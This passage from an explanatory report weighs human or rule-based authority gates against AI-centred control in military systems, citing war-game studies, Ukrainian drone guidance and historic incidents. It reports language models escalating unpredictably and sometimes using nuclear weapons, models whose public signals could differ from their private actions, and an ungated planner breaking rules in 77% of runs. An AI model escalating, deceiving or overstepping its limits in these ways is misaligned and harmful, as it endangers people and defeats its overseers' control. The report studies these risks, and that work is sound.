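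The project has a working simulator, but the page gives no simulation results. Oktenli was still buying parts and building the robot, and had not begun physical tests. The seven proposed experiments, each with at least 30 trials, include false laser readings and a severed radio link. They would compare the number of unsafe actions with and without the authority controls, which would come close to a fair test of the idea. Thirty trials could reveal a large effect but not rule out an uncommon failure. A robot that acts unsafely in 9% of runs has about a 6% chance of completing 30 without an incident.

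### Language-model war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of language models commanding entire countries in simulated crises. Five models each played eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

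*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models, though still not the latest, and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model that this was an accident.

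No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour considerably. Claude won every open-ended game against both rivals but only a third of its games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. One model seemed passive when it had unlimited time but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. Each model played only 12 games against rivals, so these win rates are imprecise, but they are a good reason to test military AI under the deadlines it will face.

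The games are weaker evidence about who should command. Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have escalated less. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. That study did not compare two ways of governing the same model.

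Real leaders also have advisers, allies, laws and lives to consider, which a war game can represent only in words. Payne's war game could be adapted into a fair test of the two designs. Researchers could rerun the same scenarios with a gate that removed the nuclear options, or with a person who had to approve each escalation, and compare the outcomes.

### What the war in Ukraine can show

Combat in Ukraine provides some of the strongest arguments for giving machines more of the work. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a pilot and an attack drone shortly before impact. With machine terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the video feed and the software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails.

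Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated the same year that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% reached them. At the midpoints of these ranges, the hit rate with autonomous guidance is five times Bondar's baseline (75% against 15%) but two and a half times Watling and Reynolds's (75% against 30%). The improvement is probably large, but neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, and units with the newest guidance may also have better pilots or pick easier targets.

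People still choose the targets, so these drones are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. The figures are good evidence for automating the last part of the flight but very little evidence for automating target selection. They also do not show how often pilots marked the wrong target. If pilots misidentified 5% of targets, 100 drones would hit fewer than one wrong target on average at a hit rate of 15%, but nearly four at 75%. Checking the target before launch or lock-on therefore becomes more important as guidance improves.

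Both sides also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but it keeps a person in control until impact. A fair test of machine guidance would therefore include cable-guided drones, because comparing it only with jammed radio drones exaggerates what a force gains by giving up human control.

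The small interceptor drones that Ukraine flies against Russian attack drones are closer to the illustrative battery. A useful comparison would give hit rates for the same interceptor when a pilot steers the final approach and when software does, against the same kind of drone and level of jamming. The total number of drones shot down is not enough, because it leaves out launches that missed and does not show whether a pilot or software was steering.

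### When human checks cost lives and when they save them

Real incidents support both designs, depending on what the person could see and how much time remained. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's automatic anti-missile gun, Phalanx, in standby mode. Phalanx might not have stopped the attack, but a defence that people must switch on is of little use if they recognise the danger only seconds before impact.

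On 26 September 1983, by contrast, a person probably prevented a serious error. A Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm because he expected a genuine first strike to involve far more missiles and had doubts about the new system. He did not pass the report on as a real attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Petrov's superiors might also have held back, so the incident does not prove that he alone prevented a war.

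Petrov had a few minutes and an independent reason to doubt the warning, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had neither. Such cases are a poor guide to how often human checks help, because dramatic failures and rescues are more likely to become famous than routine decisions. Testers at the illustrative battery could get a better estimate by running the same replays with human approval required for every target, for doubtful targets only, and for none.

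### The evidence on each measure

The ratings in the table reflect how well the evidence supports a choice between weapon designs, not how good each study is for its own purpose.

| Measure | Evidence on governance-first designs | Evidence on AI-centred designs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Gates add microseconds in simulations by Kekatos and colleagues and Qin and colleagues; human approval adds seconds or minutes | DASH tools wrote plans in seconds, compared with 16–19 minutes for people, but held no authority | Moderate for writing plans, weak for complete decisions |
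| Mission success | The evacuation planner delivered 85% of records, all lawfully | The same planner without a gate delivered 100%, but only 23% lawfully; machine guidance appears to raise drone hit rates in Ukraine, with pilots choosing the targets | Moderate within one simulation, weak for weapons |
| Wrongful engagements | Gates stopped every violation in the evacuation runs and 96.2% of unauthorised robot actions | The planner broke rules in 77% of runs without a gate; hit rates from Ukraine do not show how often the target was wrong | Weak, because neither simulation involved weapons |
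| Missed threats | The gate caused 15% of deliveries to fail; the USS Stark's automatic gun was in standby mode | No direct measurement, though faster decisions should reduce misses in large raids | Very weak |
| Link or sensor failure | The robot monitor detected 61.3% of violations that began after approval; Oktenli has proposed physical tests but not run them | Machine guidance can continue after jamming cuts the pilot's link | Moderate for steering, weak for choosing targets |
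| Traceability | The evacuation gate recorded the rule and evidence behind each refusal | The published DASH results do not measure it | Weak: one simulation shows that it is possible |
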